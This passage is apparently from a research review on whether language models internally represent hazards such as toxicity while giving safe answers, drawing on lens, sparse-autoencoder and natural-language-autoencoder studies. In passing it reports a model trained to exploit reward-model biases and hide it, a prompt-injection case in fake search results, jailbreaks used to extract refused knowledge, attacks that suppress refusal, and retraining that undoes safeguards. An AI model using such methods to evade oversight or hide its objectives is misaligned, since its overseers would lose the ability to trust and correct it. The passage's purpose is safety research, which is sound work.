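These results complicate the use of probes to study unspoken knowledge. A probe for "toxic" may be detecting the large remainder, which has little direct influence on what the model reports. Questions also seem to differ in how much they depend on the verbalizable part. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, it fell below that of a smaller intact model. Recalling chlorine's atomic number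 takes only one step, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the answer would depend on verbalizable concepts.

The method works poorly for numbers. In a test of 192 swaps in prompts about countries, months, animals and number words, 42 of 48 country swaps produced the expected answer, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The model may handle small numbers outside the verbalizable part of its internal state, or the method's directions for number tokens may not match the ones the model uses.

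### The same passage under two questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the question given to a model affects the readout. The question would make little difference if naming an entity brought all its attributes into verbalizable form. They gave the model the same short passage after one of two questions. One question asked for the next word of the passage, which required the model to respond to some property of the text, such as its tense, without naming that property. The other asked the model to name the property.

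The researchers applied the lens at every token of the passage and counted the positions where the property's label ranked among the top ten words. The passage was identical in both conditions, so any difference in the count had to come from the question.

In one example, the passage grammatically required an adjective. When the model predicted the next word, it chose the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. In another example, "past" never appeared while the model continued a passage in the past tense, but it did appear when the model had to say when the events took place.

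Four more examples covered British or American spelling, register, tone and grammatical number. The property's name appeared at few or no positions under the next-word question and at several under the naming question. The model's predictions fitted the property every time, such as when it continued the passage in British spelling with "colour". The model was therefore using information whose label the lens did not show.

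In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues separated properties of a text from the words for them. They trained probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, then removed the verbalizable part from each probe. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" still ranked far down in the lens. Telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations but left the matching probe nearly unchanged. A probe and a lens can therefore give opposite results for the same text, and both can be accurate about what they measure.

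These findings show that not every associated fact becomes verbalizable. They don't settle the case of chlorine, because tense and spelling are properties of a text, whereas toxicity is a fact about a thing the text names. Facts about named things may enter the readout more easily. When the model read a list of animals that began with "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" after that first word, though no question had asked for them. Words about danger also appear in the readout while a model reads some requests.

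However, only a limited number of such associations can be active at once. About 25 lens directions are typically active at one position and layer. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, even counting those that appeared in just one of the middle or later layers examined. Any single layer contained only one or two. When a list switched from animals to colours, the colours soon displaced the animals. So "toxic" could appear when a model reads "chlorine" and be gone by the time it produces "17".

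Word order may matter too. In the paired-question experiment, the question came before the passage, so it could affect how the model processed every token of the passage. In a prompt that begins with "Chlorine", the request comes after that word, so it can't affect the model's state there.

### Instructions to ignore a concept

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether instructions could keep a concept out of the readout. They had models copy a sentence while the prompt told them to concentrate on or ignore an unrelated concept. Told to concentrate on citrus fruits, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting while "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. Telling models to ignore the concept raised its presence above that baseline, but much less than telling them to concentrate on it did. Anthropic's *A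 global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to people who are told not to think about a white bear.

The comparison with the baseline makes an instruction to ignore citrus fruits look more counterproductive than it is, because the instruction also has to mention them. In a follow-up test, merely mentioning the target put it in the readout in most trials, nearly as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. Forbidding the model to think about the target left it at about the same level as a mention, while calling it irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level in every model tested. Naming a concept seems to bring it into the readout, and calling it irrelevant seems to partly remove it. This pattern appeared in tests with category items and arithmetic, but not in a third task, counting the characters in a line.

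If a developer tells a chatbot to avoid discussing toxicity, that instruction could make "toxic" readable in the model's internal states even during a question about chlorine's atomic number. The readout would then be weaker evidence that the word "chlorine" had activated "toxic", because it would come partly from the instruction.

The model may also use a concept in the readout to avoid naming that concept. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name a country that the sentence did not describe. When they removed the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the range where the lens gives readable results, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. The same change had little effect when the model was asked to name the country that the sentence did describe.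 If this also holds for hazardous concepts, finding one in the readout would not mean that the model was about to express it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of directions instead of borrowing one from the vocabulary. An autoencoder is a network that researchers train to reproduce its input. The sparse version approximates an internal state as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

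where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current state. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, so almost all the strengths are zero for any given state. There can be far more features than numbers in h. This follows from the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarizes as the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap.

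The features come without names, so a person or another model has to examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common. One feature that Gurnee and colleagues describe was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", which set limits on a number. The lens translated the feature's direction as "limit" in several spellings and languages, although the model was not about to output the word.

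Excluding features that mainly promote the next word, at most about 15% of SAE features lined up closely with a few lens directions. Many of the others tracked bookkeeping details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. An SAE can therefore pick up information that the lens misses, including concepts without a one-word name. For the same reason, an active SAE feature for toxicity would not show that the concept was verbalizable.

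### Natural language autoencoders

Both the lens and the SAE describe a state with items from a fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that writes free text instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbalizer takes an internal state h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to reproduce h. Training reduces the error

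L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor can better recover the state. Before this stage, the researchers train both models on summaries of the text that produced each state, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. They score the result as

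fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The descriptions have some connection to what the model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions of the description back into internal states, and shifted the model's state in the direction of the difference. This changed the planned rhyme about half the time.

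But the descriptions also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these claims tend to get the theme right and the specifics wrong, for example by naming a king from the dynasty in a text when the text did not mention him. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

In an independent test reported in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs against the source text. For each NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. The descriptions were still informative enough that another judge, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models,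 unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

Part of the problem lies in the reward. Lek and colleagues showed that, for states scaled to length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the states that the description fits. Information that rules out some of those states without moving the average earns no reward. They replaced the reward with one that depends on the whole range of possible states, which kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

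Unasked facts are especially hard to evaluate this way. Suppose an NLA describes a state from the chlorine question as involving a toxic gas. The source text doesn't mention toxicity, so a check against the text would probably count the claim as unsupported, even if the model had retrieved that fact. The claim could also come from the verbalizer, a language model that could recognize "chlorine" in the state and add "toxic" from its own weights. This is a more elaborate version of a probe memorizing its labels, and good reconstruction does not rule it out.

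*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones. In 40 conversations, a scorer based on reconstruction error ranked the true account of a state above accounts of other states in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims made false, the scorer ranked the true account higher only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description can therefore identify its state almost perfectly and still be wrong about an important detail, such as whether a substance is toxic.

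### Why an empty readout does not prove absence

The Jacobian lens is less likely to produce invented detail because it only ranks words, but it can miss things, most obviously concepts that take several tokens, which have no direction of their own. The lens showed "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Many names of chemicals and microbes would break up in the same way, while a common word such as "toxic" is more likely to appear whole.

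Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for about 12,700 common words, including ones that take several tokens. For each word, they averaged the model's states at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete, then compared the result with the average for other words. The extension recovered concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and compares it with the state. Swapping in a different state while keeping the same candidates tests whether their ranking depends on the state. Methods like these could search for a named toxin or a short phrase.

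Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain no verbalizable concepts or encode them in a way the lens cannot read. This matters for unasked facts because Hochman and colleagues found that models often assemble a fact about an entity in their early layers. The lens could miss the retrieval and pick up the fact only if later layers still hold it in a form the lens can read.

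Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense. The rest are lists of words that don't show how the words relate. If "chlorine", "toxic" and "safe" appear together, the model might represent chlorine as toxic, a quantity of it as safe, or something else in the conversation as toxic or safe. Results also depend on the cut-off, since a study that counts only the top ten words treats a concept ranked eleventh as absent.

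Outside researchers reproduced several of the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They judged the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses about what a model was doing, but less useful for confirming them. They also called for more data on false positives.

The Jacobian lens may have missed something in a comparison with NLAs. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator six transcripts and 18 claims about the model's internal states, and varied the tool it could use to check the claims. The investigator scored about as well with the Jacobian lens as with an NLA on four transcripts, and worse with the lens on the other two. The comparison favours the NLA because the reference answers came from the NLA study.

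In one of the two weaker transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The lens showed no specifically Russian words at those early positions. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so something else in the message must have been enough to prompt the switch. The early representation the NLA described would explain this, although the cue could also have come later in the message.

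## Measurements of hazardous concepts behind safe answers

No published study appears to have tested the chlorine case directly. To do so, researchers would ask a model harmless questions about dangerous things, keep only the answers that don't mention the danger, and measure how often hazard labels or operational knowledge were readable while the model wrote them. They would also ask the same questions about harmless things, because if "toxic" were as readable for zinc as for chlorine, the word "chlorine" could not be what activated it.

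The closest studies do not fully measure hazardous concepts behind safe answers to benign questions. Some used benign prompts, but either their tools were unreliable or the answers went on to mention the danger. The most careful count of such concepts behind safe answers used only harmful requests.

### Benign biology questions in a small model

The closest measurement comes from *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a project from a weekend hackathon on AI and biosecurity. DeLeeuw asked whether a model that refuses a biology question still represents the hazardous content, and compared each answer with the SAE features that were active while the model wrote it.

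A panel of judges, made up of text-matching rules and two language models, rates how far the response is a refusal, a full answer, a partial answer, a hedge or an evasion. These five ratings form a vector s. Meanwhile, an SAE decomposes the residual stream about halfway through the model. The feature activations, averaged over the tokens of the response, give five scores for biology content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and signs of deception. These form a vector f. The divergence score is

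D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

T is a 5 × 5 matrix that converts the judges' ratings into the pattern of features expected to accompany them. The cosine is 1 when the expected and measured patterns point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a higher D means a bigger mismatch between the model's words and its internal state.

Suppose we expect a clear refusal to activate only refusal features. If the measured pattern contains only those features, D is 0. If it is half refusal features and half hazard-vocabulary features, its cosine similarity to the expected pattern is 0.71, so D is 0.29.

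Since D does not identify which features caused a mismatch, the pipeline also raises flags. One marks refusals given while hazard features stayed active, and another marks compliant answers given while refusal features were active. DeLeeuw counted these flags for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 100 prompts in each of three tiers: benign, dual-use and hazard-adjacent. A typical benign prompt asks how undergraduate courses teach the way viruses enter cells. Dual-use prompts are about research with both harmless and harmful uses, and hazard-adjacent prompts come closer to dangerous biology.

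| Gemma 2 2B, per 100 prompts | Benign biology | Dual-use | Hazard-adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complied | 84 | 76 | 33 |
| Refusal features active despite compliance | 82 | 76 | 33 |
| Model refused | 16 | 24 | 67 |
| Hazard features active despite refusal | 5 | 19 | 39 |

Refusal features were active during compliance on 82 benign prompts. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology in general rather than hazards. If the flag applies only to compliant answers, as its name implies, refusal features were active in almost every answer the model gave in any tier, and the drop from 82 to 33 reflects only how often the model complied. Features that are active on any text would produce the same counts, because all the prompts were about biology.

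The number of refusals with active hazard features rises from 5 to 39 across the tiers, but the total number of refusals rises too. Hazard features were active in about 31% of refusals in the benign tier, 79% in the dual-use tier and 58% in the hazard-adjacent tier. The five benign cases also don't help with the chlorine question, because in each of them the model had refused a harmless request.

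Neither flag counts cases where hazard features are active during a compliant answer to a benign question. The pipeline computes a hazard score for every response, so the same data could be used to count them. The count would be hard to interpret, though, because each score is an average over the words of the answer. An explanation of how viruses enter cells has to mention viruses and infection, and a feature for hazard vocabulary might simply respond to those words. An answer that is only a number, such as "17", would avoid this problem because it contains no hazard vocabulary.

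It is also doubtful that the hazard features represent hazards. DeLeeuw chose features by how much their activation differed between high-tier and low-tier prompts, without first checking what they meant. A later look at the top features on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, showed that many encode general technical or governance vocabulary. *CRISP* (2025), a method for removing hazardous knowledge from models, also selects features statistically, choosing those that are more active on hazardous text than on harmless text, and had a similar problem. Most of the features it selected fit biosecurity concepts, but two of those selected for Gemma 2 2B seemed to concern flowers and financial crises.

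Even a correctly identified feature could represent either a hazard label or operational knowledge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to both concrete instances and abstract discussion of a concept, such as code with a security hole and a text about security holes. Some of these features relate to dangerous content, including biological weapons. The researchers warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies differs from being able to lie and from lying. Hazard feature activity during an answer about biosafety is at least as consistent with a label as with knowledge of a procedure.

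The divergence score, D, cannot yet rank new prompts by hazard, because its ordering of the tiers depends on how the calibration prompts are worded. For the main results, DeLeeuw fitted T on the same 75 prompts used for the test. The average D was 0.467 for benign prompts and 0.669 for hazard-adjacent ones, a difference of 1.29 standard deviations. Calibrating on differently worded prompts reversed the order of the tiers, with a difference of −0.967.

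D seemed to do better on a newer model, Gemma 4 E2B, where it averaged 0.896 for 59 compliant answers and 0.249 for 16 refusals, with no overlap. This separation may add little information about the model's internal state beyond what was clear from its answers. The scores hardly varied within each group, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004, although the prompts ranged from benign to hazard-adjacent. If f were nearly the same for every response, D would depend only on the judges' ratings and would show the same kind of gap. DeLeeuw trained the SAE for this model during the hackathon and does not consider it a validated hazard detector.

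Gemma 2 shows a faint sign of a real internal difference. Benign and dual-use prompts received similar numbers of compliant answers, 84 and 76, but their average D was 0.473 and 0.675, so the judges' ratings probably can't explain the whole gap. However, DeLeeuw picked the features because they differed between tiers, and a difference in vocabulary alone could produce the result.

These models did not refuse consistently. When the prompts described a category of question instead of asking one, Gemma 2 hedged on all 22 hazard-adjacent prompts and refused none. Gemma 4 refused 65 of 75 prompts with its usual chat formatting and none without it. In a test with only three or four prompts per category, Gemma 2 also refused 25 to 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal in the United States but not biologically toxic. Refusal features in such a model could be responding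 to taboo subjects or to formatting.

### Safety words that appear while a model is still reading

Better evidence on hazard labels comes from a much larger model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared one of Anthropic's production models with its base model, the version before post-training. During post-training, developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, and this stage includes refusal training.

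In one prompt, a user says they took the painkiller Tylenol and that the pain is gone. The user reports a standard dose in one version and a dangerous overdose in another. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the word "is" in the remark about the pain, before the user had asked for anything. The post-trained model's readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose, and "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose. The base model's readout was the same for both doses, with words such as "pain", "now" and "feels".

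The standard-dose version resembles the chlorine question in that the user had done nothing dangerous and had not yet asked about safety, but the readout still contained words about safety. The word "maximum" suggests that the model had recalled a limit on the dose. Yet the words describe the dose as safe. The model seems to have assessed the situation, since "dangerous" was not among the five highest-ranked words even though the drug can be dangerous. If this pattern extends to other substances, a harmless question about chlorine might bring up "safe", or no safety word at all, instead of "toxic". This is weak evidence because it comes from one token at one layer of one example, and the prompt states a dose, which invites comparison with a limit.

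To see whether the effect was general, Gurnee and colleagues wrote ten messages in which a user innocently describes a hazardous situation, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. They chose the words "danger", "unsafe", "warning" and "toxic" and tracked the highest rank any of them reached in the lens at each token. During the user's message, at least one of these words ranked at or near the top in the post-trained model, but typically none did in the base model. Once the models began to answer, these words ranked at the top in both.

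The measure takes the best rank anywhere in the message, so a long message has many chances to produce a hit. This cannot explain the difference between the models, which both read the same messages. But any of the four words could produce the hit, so the result is not specific to "toxic".

The researchers link the difference to how each model uses its internal states as it processes a user's words. A base model needs them to predict the user's next word, but a post-trained model no longer has to make that prediction and can use the same positions to prepare a reply. Two other sets of prompts showed the same pattern. In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high before the reply began. In seven prompts that told the model to think of an item but not name it yet, the lens showed the item the model later named.

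In these tests, the model went on to express what had appeared early, so the hazard words may have been preparation for a warning, which someone sanding old paint without protection needs. The results show that a post-trained model can supply a hazard label that the user did not mention or ask for. They don't show that it does so when the danger has no bearing on the reply, such as when a user asks for an atomic number. All four words on the list were labels, so the results apply only to labels.

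A model's internal assessment of danger can also be missing from its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 ran a web search and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. At one position in those results, the readout was full of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggest an attempt to manipulate the model through the text it reads. The model's reply did not mention the results at all. This is only one transcript, and the text really was deceptive, so the case is far from a harmless question. It shows that such a label can be readable inside the model even when the answer contains no warning.

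Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. On neutral prompts, such as a multiplication problem, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its reply. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

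A benign question can therefore come with readable content that belongs in neither the question nor the answer. But the multiplication problem had not triggered "reward". Training had made the words appear across all kinds of prompts. A model with extensive safety training might likewise have safety words active in every conversation, which is one more reason to compare chlorine with a harmless element.

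### A danger that the request did not mention

The lens experiments recorded hazard labels without testing whether those labels changed the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a request in which an unmentioned danger did change the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024, to write an advertisement for cleaning with two common household products that release a toxic gas when mixed. The request didn't mention the gas, any danger or any wish to harm anyone, but the model refused. It would write an advertisement for either product alone.

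To trace what led to the refusal, the researchers built a substitute for the model in which features replace the MLPs' neurons. The substitute has 30 million features across all its layers, and like SAE features, many of them stand for recognizable concepts. The researchers used it to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the output. They traced the graph backwards from the word "I", because the model's refusals usually begin with "I apologize". Since the graph describes the substitute, they then checked the explanation by suppressing groups of features in the real model.

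The model refused when the prompt named both products but not when it named only one, so it must have drawn on something it knew about the combination. This behaviour alone shows that a fact about danger, absent from the prompt, contributed to the refusal.

The two single-product requests are closer to the chlorine question, since household cleaners are hazardous but asking for an advertisement is harmless. The model complied with both. The published graph traces only the refusal, so it doesn't show whether the concept of each product's danger was also active, without affecting the answer, when the model wrote about that product alone.

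The example also blurs the distinction between hazard labels and operational knowledge. The hazard comes from a combination, so people have to know what not to combine in order to avoid it, and product labels print such facts as warnings. The fact the model recalled is best described as a hazard label, but it is more specific than the word "dangerous", and a strict definition of operational knowledge would include it.

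Beyond this example, Lindsey and colleagues found a general pattern behind refusals. Some features respond to particular dangers, such as software backdoors, mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining. These feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful requests, typically when a person makes one in a conversation with an assistant, and those features in turn promote a refusal. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a common response. On this account, a feature for a danger could be active during a harmless question without causing a refusal, as long as the features for harmful requests stayed inactive.

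Another case in the same paper supports the view that this model recognizes dangerous things separately from dangerous requests. Given a disguised request, the model wrote the name of a weapon and began to answer before it refused. When it wrote the name, two features related to harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak activation on an undisguised version of the request. Strongly activating a feature that represents making the weapon could trigger an immediate refusal. Activating features that respond to the weapon's name in general contexts raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, and never made it the most likely outcome.

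The researchers selected these examples. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how common they are. Some interventions elsewhere in the paper also had to be much stronger than what the model produced by itself, which suggests that the graphs leave out part of the mechanism.

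### Hazardous words behind refusals

Yang and colleagues made the most systematic measurement of hazardous concepts behind safe answers. They asked whether two models that refuse equally reliably can differ in the hazardous concepts readable inside them. They used the 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen1.5, a family of open models from 2024.

For each model size, the researchers trained two versions. One went straight to safety training, in which it learned safe responses to 1,000 prompts. The other first learned harmful responses to those prompts and then went through the same safety training. Afterwards, both versions complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviour. The researchers repeated the procedure three times for each size.

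They then gave both versions 800 harmful requests, 100 for each of eight types of hazard, such as physical harm, privacy abuse, cyber abuse and economic wrongdoing. At four points in each response, they applied the Jacobian lens to layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the model and took the top 20 words. A language model judged each word from the request, the type of hazard and the word alone, without knowing which version it came from. In one pass it rated whether the word named a concrete harm relevant to the request, and in another it assigned the word a function. The main measure was

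count = number of the 20 words that name a concrete harm and serve as a harmful goal or a means

contrast = average count after harmful and then safety training − average count after safety training alone

The study is unusual because it counts operational content and excludes words that merely identify a hazard.

The average contrast was positive at all three model sizes, at 0.106 for the 4B model and about 0.07 for the other two. The 4B version with the harmful history thus had roughly one extra word in every nine lists of 20, and the other sizes had one in every 14 or 15. The contrast was near zero in the first layer and increased in later layers, reaching 0.255 near the middle of the 4B model.

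The contrast was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and hazard type. The exceptions were physical harm in the smallest model, and cyber abuse and identity-targeted abuse in the largest. With three training runs per size, the differences between hazard types are too uncertain to support much interpretation.

The researchers also checked how far the result depended on the lens, using one training run for each size.

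| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each version, top 20 words | +0.111 | +0.121 | +0.100 |
| The same lens, top 10 words | +0.063 | +0.072 | +0.057 |
| Logit lens, top 20 words | −0.006 | +0.052 | +0.035 |
| One Jacobian lens fitted to the original model, top 20 words | +0.136 | +0.302 | +0.242 |

The logit lens found no clear difference in the smallest model and less than half the difference in the others, so an audit that relied on it could have missed much of the contrast. The last row shows that using one shared lens for both versions, instead of fitting a lens to each, more than doubled the contrast in the two larger models. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size depends heavily on how the lens is fitted, which is a reason for caution about the magnitudes.

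Of 110 words that the judge had rated as explicit hazards, a human annotator confirmed 107 (97.3%), which supports the relevance ratings. The audit did not cover the separate pass that classified each word as a goal, a means or only a sign that the model had recognized the danger. The distinction that matters most for operational knowledge therefore rests on the language model judge alone.

That judgment follows a generous rule, under which a word counts as a means if it could advance the harmful outcome in the context of the request, even if it also implies a goal. "Secret" counted, for example. The main count also adds goals and means together, so it can rise without any additional word for a means. The study found vocabulary that an unsafe answer might use. Such words are closer to operational knowledge than "toxic" is, but nobody has shown that they reflected a procedure inside the model.

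The study included no benign prompts, so it does not establish how often such words would appear when a user asks something harmless. A model has to process a harmful request to refuse it, and that processing would probably bring up related goals and means. The comparison between versions controls for this because both received the same requests, so it supports the claim that earlier harmful training leaves a trace even after refusals look the same.

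Each version also wrote its own refusals, and the researchers took their readouts along that text. A refusal that named the harm in more detail could put more harmful words into the lens readouts, so some of the contrast might come from wording.

Yang and colleagues also tested how easily the refusals broke down. They trained both versions on the same harmful examples and measured compliance with HarmBench requests throughout training. The table gives the extra rise in compliance, in percentage points, for the version with the harmful history compared with the other version.

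| Harmful examples in retraining | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +6.7 | +12.1 | +4.1 |
| 600 | +6.9 | +7.4 | +3.4 |
| 1,000 | +2.7 | +0.5 | +5.7 |

After 200 examples, the 4B version with the harmful history complied with 44.8% of the requests, compared with 32.9% for the other version. By 1,000 examples, the two rates were almost equal. In the largest model the gap persisted, but at some stages it was smaller than the variation between runs.

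Models that seemed equally safe were therefore not equally robust. The three sizes fall in the same order for the readout contrast and for the gap after 200 examples, with 4B first and 7B last, but the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The match also does not show what caused the weaker refusals. Harmful training could have made the hazardous words more readable and, separately, made compliance easier to relearn. To test whether the hazardous concepts themselves weakened the refusals, researchers would have to suppress those concepts and repeat the retraining, which this study did not do.

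## What refusal training changes and what it leaves in place

If hazardous concepts can be active behind a refusal, and perhaps behind an ordinary answer, it is tempting to conclude that refusal training is a weak safeguard. The argument runs as follows:

1. Refusal training changes what a model says.
2. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model's weights.
3. That knowledge is active even during ordinary questions.
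4. A safeguard that acts only on the answer is therefore fragile.

There is good evidence that hazardous knowledge stays in the weights after refusal training, and weaker evidence that it is active during ordinary questions. The conclusion does not depend on whether it is active.

### What stays in the weights

The best evidence that hazardous knowledge survives refusal training is that a little retraining makes it accessible again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training on harmful material. That is too little to teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge in its later answers must already have been in its weights. Yang and colleagues also found that harmful retraining restored unsafe behaviour faster in some models than in others, even though their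 answers had been equally safe beforehand.

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for refused information in the internal states of three small chat models. They chose questions that such models tend to decline, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, so the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts that get past refusal) to obtain the models' own numbers, which served as labels. They then gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by the name of an occupation, country or person, and trained linear probes on the internal state at the last token.

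For the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, the probes' predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. Probes trained on the base models, which do not refuse, sometimes worked on the chat versions too. Where they did, post-training had left the representation largely in place. The probes transferred much worse for political figures and invented names.

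This is also the most direct evidence that refused information can be active when nobody asks for it, because the sentence contains no request. Each entity supplied only one sentence, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing the test entities, as they might have done with the periodic table. But a probe for IQ may be predicting the refused number from a related attribute, such as how much schooling an occupation requires. The researchers also report only the best layer for each attribute, which makes the results look stronger. The attributes were mostly statistics and stereotypes, which are much simpler than operational knowledge.

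Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the models use this information. They had the models compare pairs of entities and built a ranking from the results. For two attributes of occupations, the ranking's correlation with the probe's predictions was above 0.7. However, the models made these comparisons only after another jailbreak. The result shows that two ways around refusal give similar answers, but not whether the information influences answers the models give without a jailbreak.

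### What activation adds

Two models could have the same hazardous facts in their weights, but the word "chlorine" might activate "toxic" in the first model whatever the question, and in the second only when the question calls for it. If someone disables refusal in both models and makes a harmful request, the request itself will activate the relevant knowledge. Both models are therefore equally vulnerable to misuse, although only the first has "toxic" active when asked for chlorine's atomic number.

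Stored knowledge is therefore a weakness whether or not benign questions activate it. Activation would add to the weakness if it let hazardous knowledge leak into benign answers or changed how readily the model refuses. For instance, a model could refuse benign questions if an active hazard label were enough on its own to trigger a refusal.

### Dangerous things, harmful requests and refusals

Models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) compared internal states at two tokens. At the last token of the user's request, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat formatting, just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When the model was about to answer a harmful request, its state therefore grouped with those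 for harmful requests at the first token and with those for accepted requests at the second.

The researchers derived one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, then added a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the model's internal state for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This supports the view that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, although a direction that merely promotes words of rejection would also favour "No", regardless of whether the model judged the request harmful.

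Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 models. Models mostly refuse the requests that are harmful, which makes the two signals hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore looked at requests on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let π(A) be the probability that A's harmfulness score is higher for a request that only A refused than for one that only B refused, and define π(B) the same way for B. Their statistic is

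Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores depend only on the request, they rank the requests identically, so whatever raises π(A) lowers π(B) and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decision, Π is positive. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word as the score gave 0.45.

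The harmfulness signal is thus largely independent of the decision to refuse, but it is shallower than saying a model "knows" a request is harmful would suggest. When Mishra and colleagues used prompts whose wording disguised whether they were harmful, the published version of the signal ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did so 75% of the time. A linear probe trained on the same internal states reached 81%, about the same as classifiers given only a numerical summary of the text. When a disguised harmful prompt gets past refusal, the model may therefore also have failed to represent it as harmful.

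*HARC* (2026) found that some attacks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact, while others suppress both. Signs of harm then return as the model writes its answer, but in successful attacks they return too late to change the answer.

In all these experiments, harmfulness is a property of the request. A question about chlorine's atomic number mentions a dangerous substance but requests nothing harmful, so the concept "toxic" can be active while the harmfulness signal stays low. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes how early layers detect harm in context and a small set of neurons near the output then determines whether the model answers or refuses.

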